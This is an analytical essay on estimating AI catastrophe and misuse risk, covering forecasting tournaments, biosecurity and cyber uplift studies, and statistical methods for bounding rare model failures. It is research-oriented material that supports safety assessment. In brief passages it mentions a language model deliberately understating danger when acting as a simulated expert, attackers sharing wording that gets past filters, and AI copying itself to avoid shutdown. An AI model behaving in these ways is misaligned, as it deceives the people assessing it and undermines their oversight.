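Plentiful data may not help much either. Researchers who compiled data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and the frequency of attacks. As an exercise, titotal extrapolated this relationship to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds seven more. A slight downward bend in the trend would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

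A probability chosen to sound modest can also be far wrong. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, because 1% sounds overconfident. According to titotal, the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes 5% about 700 times too high.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make an outcome seem too unlikely. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination, and titotal suspects that Silver overlooked how strongly success at one stage predicted success at the next. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) raises a related problem for models in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that,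 for someone with no evidence either way, the relationships between the layers make the probability of doom higher than it first appears.

These mistakes push in both directions, so they are a reason to distrust low estimates as well as high ones.

### Replies in defence of the numbers

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still make a judgement, but one that is harder to check. Two officials may agree that a catastrophe is "unlikely" when one means 20% and the other 0.1%. Numbers also make it possible to track how opinion shifts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the collective probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion.

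An extinction forecast can't be tested directly, but the forecaster can be tested on related predictions. Suppose a pessimist gives an 80% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will black out a country within five years, and a skeptic gives 1%. A blackout would be strong evidence for the pessimist's view of AI, and five years without one would be weaker evidence for the skeptic's. Neither outcome would test the remaining steps from a blackout to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of milestones, so this reply to them defends forecasting in general better than it defends p(doom).

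A more damaging reply is that the critics' own claims about risk are open to the same charge of unreliability. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One can sometimes know that a policy raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but that takes data or a theory about what causes the risk, and they have argued that forecasters have neither. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. If nobody knows the risk, it seems just as important to ask how those policies would perform if it were high.

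They defend the asymmetry by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they set aside possible causes of underestimation. This is a coherent political position, but it doesn't follow from the weakness of the forecasts. Someone could equally put the burden, as Russell does, on companies whose products might endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

Regulators in other fields act without reliable probabilities. An article in Lawfare describes one way to do this, called maximin, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin applies when catastrophe is more than a trivial possibility, so somebody still has to judge whether the possibility is trivial. It also gives no clear answer if restrictions could themselves lead to catastrophe.

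### Failures that nobody can list in advance

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to applying hardware safety techniques to AI, including fault trees, a standard PRA tool. These techniques work for parts that fail at random and at measured rates. Software fails systematically, meaning that a design flaw causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Machine learning makes this harder to analyse because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns, so they can't identify its possible failures from the design.

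One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer detection system trained on too few images of darker skin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it misses 50% of cancers on dark skin and 5% on light skin. It would miss 9.5% of all cancers in a clinic where 10% of cancers are on dark skin, but 32% in a clinic where 60% are. A systematic failure can therefore have a measurable rate, but only for a particular group of patients.

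Khlaaf wants assessors to define the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, as engineers do for self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city. General-purpose models have no such defined conditions, and she considers their overall risk intractable to evaluate because they have so many uses. She would assess each application separately. Her method still ranks hazards by probability and severity, but it does not specify how to determine the probability.

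### Which objections reach models of misuse

The lack of a reference class is most serious for extinction. SaferAI's cyber models start from records of real attacks, so the objection applies mainly to their estimates of what AI adds to the risk. A model of biological attacks has far fewer cases to draw on, and almost none with mass casualties. Forecasters can also check their estimates of ransomware losses against new, if imperfect, figures every year, but they may never get a useful test of their estimates for an engineered pandemic.

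The problems that titotal describes also affect estimates of cyberattack risk. The wording of a question can sway experts who estimate an attacker's chance of success, and modelers have to extrapolate when they include losses larger than any on record.

Khlaaf's objection applies differently to misuse, because the AI may be working as designed when it helps a criminal. A risk model of one attack on one kind of target also specifies the conditions of use, much as she recommends. Her point about systematic failure matters more for safeguards. A filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests in tests won't stop 99% of attackers if they share the wording that gets through.

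A government that restricts AI because of a misuse model also owes people an explanation, but it can give a fuller one because they can see the model's steps, dispute a probability and find out how much the result changes. This partly meets the demand for reasons, though it doesn't make the estimates accurate.

### The position since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor maintain and extend their view in their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute. They write that they "have not tried to quantify probabilities", and they make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), the paper repeats the contrast between AI risk estimates and the data behind insurance prices, and recommends funding research on risks and building systems to monitor them.

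*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, May 2026), also published by the Knight Institute, addresses cyber and biological risks. It responds to a writer who thinks AI could quickly become dangerous in many new fields, and that governments should therefore be able to restrict what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience instead, but concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

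Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, lists its objections to extraordinary intervention. Such measures respond to anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. None of these objections depends on the quality of the estimates. A perfectly calibrated risk model would resolve much of the 2024 essay's criticism, but the harms would still be anticipated ones. Policymakers can't wait for extinction to be demonstrated, however, and the 2024 essay acknowledges that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late.

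## Whether expert judgement yields usable probabilities

Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a rough test of this claim, a tournament on human extinction with 169 participants. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They exchanged arguments for four months and could earn money by persuading each other.

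The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and a quarter giving 0.25% or less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

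People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of each answer probably reflects a general outlook rather than knowledge of AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of change in forecasts puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians. They argue that it makes more sense if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when the outcome can't embarrass them for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

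The experts weren't a random sample either. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quotes the full report as finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom consider AI a leading threat to humanity. The experts' median forecast could still be right, but it shouldn't be treated as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

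In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether longer engagement would narrow the disagreement between eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk, which has little to do with the skeptics' arguments.

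The groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. They used different reference classes: the skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Eight weeks of discussion gave neither group much reason to switch.

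### The same 10% for different events

Well-known individuals also publish estimates, many of them close to 10%. The first four in this table come from AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, an incomplete list of figures up to 2023. The last comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

| Person and year | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
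| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe by 2120 from AI whose goals conflict with ours |
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that can plan and act strategically |
| Rohin Shah, 2019 | 10% | AI not going well, if one research community does no additional safety work |
| Paul Christiano, 2019 | 10% | How much worse the future is, on average, because of failure to align AI |
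| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | Human extinction from AI within the next decade |

Christiano's figure is an average loss, not the probability of an event. An average loss of 10% could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. Shah's figure depends on a condition that may not hold, and "not going well" covers much more than extinction.

The time span matters just as much. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a century would be about 0.1% a year, and 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year. The estimate from Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, therefore implies a much higher annual risk than Ord's. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article shortens Hubinger's time span to "this decade", which would make the risk 2% or 3% a year.

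Asking more researchers would reduce the effect of any one odd answer, but it wouldn't remove a bias they share. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that critics of a large AI Impacts survey worry about non-response, since the researchers who answer may hold different views from those who don't.

Splitting the question into steps doesn't bring people together either. Carlsmith originally estimated the risk by 2070 as a product of six conditional probabilities, covering whether people can build such systems, have strong reasons to, find safe ones much harder to make, and so on up to catastrophe:

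0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

AI Impacts records that Nate Soares used Carlsmith's six steps and got 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Soares's total requires an average of about 96% per step, while Carlsmith's average was about 61%. Comparing their estimates for each step shows where they disagree, which the totals alone would not, but it doesn't show who is right.

### Forecasts that have come due

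Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
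| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, Bayesian updating would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI progress by about 65. But all four probably reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the factor is closer to 3.

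Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so their overall accuracy is no reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between people's short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risks. With only 38 questions, it could have missed a weak relationship, but so far a good short-range record gives no reason to prefer a high estimate or a low one.

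Individual superforecasters and experts easily outperformed educated members of the public, but they failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat a rule that extended existing trends. These results are a reason to combine estimates, and to check what a simple rule would predict before paying for a panel.

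### The risk of an epidemic

Forecasts of misuse concern nearer events than extinction, and experts know more about how those events could happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and the median expert's estimate was 0.3%.

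The institute then asked what the risk would be if AI reached certain levels of ability. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

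The 0.3% is easy to misread as the risk without AI. It is an average over everything that AI might be able to do by then. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will match the virologists, and a 1.5% risk of an epidemic if it does. For the overall risk to be 0.3%, the risk if AI doesn't match them has to be about 0.17%, since

0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%

The 0.3% estimate no longer applies once AI matches the virologists on the test. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

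Taken literally, then, the experts' answers implied a risk of 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, the median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two samples differed, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result suggests caution about conditional forecasts. People may expect a test result to alarm them and then find reasons, perhaps good ones, to discount it when it arrives.

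Events would take far too long to show which figure is right. A year without such an epidemic is almost as likely if the annual risk is 1.5% as if it is 0.3%, so it would take about 250 years without one to produce odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. Researchers who want to check these experts within a lifetime have to test the beliefs behind their estimates.

### From hacking tasks to probabilities

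*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pilots SaferAI's method for turning benchmark results into probabilities on a single step of an attack, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company creates and deploys malware. Experts were told that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, and were then asked to estimate its success rate with AI. Five Cybench tasks, which the fastest human teams had solved in between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours, served as the limit of the AI's ability.

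The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with an AI that could solve even the hardest tasks. The researchers invited twenty experts, but only seven finished, and the researchers then excluded answers from two who had misunderstood the question. The experts had fifteen minutes per task, and some felt inclined to raise their estimate each time simply because the tasks got harder.

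The most useful result is how the experts disagreed. They worked in two groups, which gave similar answers for the easiest task. For the second task, the groups' raw estimates averaged 41.5% and 27.7%, which implied uplifts of 16.5 and less than 3 percentage points respectively. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from an AI that could solve the task. The second thought that few criminals know how to use AI well, and that hacking puzzles are neat and isolated while real malware involves many connected problems.

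Murray and colleagues attribute the split to the arguments that each group settled on in discussion. That can't be the whole explanation, because the averages were already 43% and 27% before the groups discussed the second task, although they had already discussed the first. Agreement within each group is weak evidence of accuracy. If the organisers had invited only one group, its narrow range would have looked like a consensus.

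Murray and colleagues conclude that more hacking puzzles won't help, because the experts disagree about what a solved puzzle means for a real attack. They recommend experiments that measure uplift more directly. Their finding is the strongest evidence so far that modelling helps locate disagreements, even if the resulting probabilities deserve little trust.

### Language models as stand-ins for experts

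SaferAI's panel of five specialists, all simulated by a language model, gave much lower totals than human experts did in the one cyber scenario that both assessed. The two sets of estimates aren't entirely comparable, because Murray and colleagues used a different Cybench task for each to represent the best AI of the day.

The obvious objection is that the method is circular, because a language model is estimating how dangerous language models are. Any mistake it makes about what such systems can do carries over into the risk estimate. A model that deliberately understated the danger would be worse, and the estimate alone wouldn't reveal it. The usual check is to compare the model's answers with those of human experts, but the model learned from text that includes experts' published opinions, so agreement may show only that it imitates experts well. That is weak evidence that its estimates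 are accurate if nobody knows whether the experts' are.

Five simulated specialists also provide less information than five people, since they share the same training. When n estimates have equally large errors with a correlation of r between each pair, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. Five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent experts. If the correlation among the simulated specialists is 0.8, the five count as 1.2. A narrow range across them therefore mostly measures how consistently one model answers.

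One advantage of language models over human panels is that researchers can measure their accuracy much faster, by asking them thousands of questions about events that took place after their training data ends. A good score would justify using the models for similar questions, but it would be weaker support for their estimates of how much AI helps an attacker, unless some of the test questions were about that.

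### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped people with almost no laboratory experience. Benchmarks had given reason to expect a large uplift. By early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers that METR (2026) published. Those questions did not test whether AI could guide a beginner through laboratory work.

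Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked on laboratory tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know who had used AI. The main measure, registered before the trial began, was how many participants completed three core tasks.

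Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

Even an interval this wide constrains a risk model. The trial is strong evidence against assuming that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing this work by ten, at least for these models and conditions. But if expected damage were proportional to that chance, applying the interval to a baseline of $100 million would give anything from $24 million to $262 million.

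Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in the trial in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data, but the researchers chose it after learning how few people had finished. People with AI also did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Helping more people to start and get further could matter to an attacker who has more than eight weeks.

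*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a fivefold effect, but not a doubling. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

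The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't settle how much today's systems help. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker might not have, but only four hours of training in using AI. Two fifths of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Predictions registered before the results

Before the trial's results were known, the 77 people whom Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted how many novices in each group would complete the core tasks, so the trial also tested their forecasts.

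| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about the success rate with AI. If it had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. But they may have been right about the uplift. Their medians imply that AI raises the success rate by a factor of 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. Their failure is therefore much weaker evidence against using their forecasts for the ratio than for the rate.

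In the earlier surveys, AI passed difficult tests sooner than experts expected. In the survey about the laboratory trial, most forecasters overestimated what novices would achieve with AI that had passed those tests. Adjusting all expert estimates in the same direction therefore wouldn't correct them. Superforecasters gave the lower figures both times, which made them less accurate about the tests and more accurate about the trial, although the differences between groups in the trial survey weren't statistically significant. They may have predicted the trial better because they generally expect less change, rather than because they understood novices better.

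After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it in a repeat with newer models, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. They expected 7% to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

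Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. This range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, and it is narrower than the variation expected from chance in a single trial. If the true rate were 7%, a trial of the same size would typically produce a result about 3 percentage points higher or lower. A success rate of 25% in a repeat trial would count heavily against the forecasters' judgement. It would also show whether they raise their estimates of the outbreak risk as they said they would.

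Testing experts' forecasts against the results of many experiments is the best way to settle whether experts can supply the numbers used in risk models. Jackson and colleagues say that Bayesian networks are limited by the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts. For example, about nine in ten of the ranges that a well-calibrated expert gives with 90% confidence should contain the true value. Suppose an expert registers such ranges for 20 unrelated experiments, on questions like how much AI speeds up writing malware or how often a filter stops a novice. A well-calibrated expert would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time, so a score that low would be good evidence of overconfidence. The organisers should also score a simple rule, such as predicting the result of the last similar experiment, to check whether the expert's forecasts improve on it.

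The prospects are poorer for forecasts of extinction. The worried and skeptical groups in the 2023 project looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

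## How small a failure probability testing can support

A developer can estimate how often an AI model fails by running it many times and counting the failures. This needs no expert panel, and it works well for failures that happen once in a hundred or a thousand uses. For much rarer failures, the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical, and even a test with no failures supports only a weak claim about the failure rate.

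### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a run with no failures, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The upper limit is therefore the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

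p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure probability, at 95% confidence. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a limit of 0.3%. Some researchers want a limit of one in 100 million for the worst outcomes, which takes about 300 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the same limit takes about 474 million trials.

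Published AI tests are usually far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no sign of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. The upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 930, so this result is compatible with roughly 1,000 failures in a million uses. The paper also notes that OpenAI reported 0.0% on one measure for GPT-6 Astra. A reader can't turn that into an upper limit without knowing the number of samples.

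At a hypothetical price of one cent each, 300 million trials consisting of short conversations would cost $3 million, which may be affordable. But if each trial is a task that takes an AI agent an hour, the trials would take 34,000 years of running time. Something also has to judge every result. If an automated judge misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure probability doubles. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 trials, people have 30,000 false alarms to check.

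### What a clean record implies about future use

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examine how much confidence a period without failures can justify. A simple Bayesian version starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n runs without a failure, the chance of m more is

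∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If m equals n, the answer is just over one half. A system that has worked a million times without failing therefore has only about an even chance of getting through the next million. To be 95% confident about the next million, the tester would need a clean record of about 19 million.

The result depends on the prior. Someone who initially gives the system a 50% chance of being perfect, and otherwise uses the uniform prior, will be 99.9% sure it is perfect after 1,000 clean runs. But that confidence comes mostly from assuming that an imperfect system would probably fail often. A mathematical proof could justify a strong initial belief that the system is perfect, since it doesn't rest on sampling. Without such a proof, it is hard to believe that a language model, which picks its words partly at random,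 has a failure rate of exactly zero.

Littlewood and Strigini were considering systems such as aircraft controls, which were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

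Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up early. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing the amount of testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the fix. AI developers face the same difficulty whenever they retrain a model to remove a bad behaviour.

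Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They find that standard statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing for life-critical software, and that models of how reliability improves during debugging don't remove the need. They also challenge the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. The same assumption matters for an AI model with a separate monitor. Confirming by testing alone that both fail together on no more than one request in 100 million would again take hundreds of millions of trials.

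### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by making the failure more common in testing and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model fails only when a request contains a certain phrase, which appears in one request in a million. A tester puts the phrase in 10% of requests, 100,000 times its normal share, and counts each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure. If 100 out of 1,000 trials fail, they count as 0.001 of a failure, and dividing by the 1,000 trials gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million.

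A cause of failure that the tester doesn't know about can make the estimate too low. If another phrase also causes failures and appears in one request in 100,000, but never in the altered sample, the true rate is eleven times the estimate, and the tester couldn't detect the error from the results.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with one that uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They asked how often a small model would choose a given token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely continuation of a random input. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each type to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them.

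The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the model more likely to produce the target token. The main activation method split each recorded set of activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counted how many of these would produce the token, which gives the right answer only if the two parts vary independently.

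Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But many of the estimates were zero, where Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined, so they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer testing a real system couldn't do this, because the true probability is what it is trying to estimate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same models using an error measure that can handle estimates of zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the activation method's estimates were too high. Their alternative divides a rare event into stages. If one in ten sets of activations passes each of eight stages, for instance, the overall probability is one in 100 million. This method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied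 more from token to token. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older activation method scored better because it tended to overestimate. A cautious regulator may prefer that tendency, but seeing it in one experiment does not establish an upper bound on the risk.

Other researchers have studied longer outputs instead of single tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, report that this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful answers with a probability of around one in 10,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model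 unchanged and allocate more of the samples to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the failure.

Yang and colleagues train an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event. Simple counting takes around 100 billion samples to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10%. In tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, their method used 128 samples per estimate, after the copy was trained, for events rarer than one in 10 million. On average across these events, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The events were mostly harmless, such as a certain token appearing in the output, and were chosen because researchers can calculate their true probabilities. The method can still miss kinds of failure that the altered copy rarely produces, and the usual check on the estimate's stability may not reveal the problem.

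Reichherzer and colleagues tested more realistic failures. They used an 8-billion-parameter model that further training had made less likely to write insecure code. They reversed the effect of that training, then pushed the model beyond its original state until insecure code was common enough to count, and extrapolated back to estimate its rate in the trained model. With about 1,000 judged samples at a time, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting.

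On longer programs, the extrapolation was about eight times too low in one case and five times too high in another. Importance sampling on the same samples did much worse in some cases. On one task, the altered model produced none of the insecure programs that accounted for the real failures, and the estimate was nearly 80 times too low. The rarest failures in the study had a probability of a few in 100,000, so the results don't show that the method works at one in 100 million. The method also requires the tester to know which failure to look for and to have access to two versions of the model.

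### Forecasting from the most dangerous requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave when it receives many more requests than its developer tested. A model may refuse a request most of the time but occasionally answer it. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour the request's elicitation probability. Even if the model refuses every request in testing, some requests will have had a higher elicitation probability than others.

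They find that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests grows predictably with the size of the set. If Q(n) is the highest value expected among n requests, then roughly

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten highest values in the test. In an invented example, the highest probability is one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase.

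| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

Small chances also add up across requests. If 100,000 requests each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one produces them is 63%.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a request produces the behaviour being tested) among as many as 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate directly. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of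 ten of the actual value.

Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, rather than the most dangerous ones, was too low 72% of the time.

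The forecasts assume that the pattern continues beyond the test. The experiments cover increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of requests, while a popular model may receive billions. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but haven't checked it. They also assume that requests after release resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers.

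### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use past examples to give a guarantee about the next one, however the model works internally. Suppose a company has a program that scores how dangerous a request looks, and wants to miss at most 5% of dangerous requests. The company collects 99 dangerous requests and blocks any request that scores at least as high as the fifth lowest of them. If the next dangerous request comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It gets through only if it ranks among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%.

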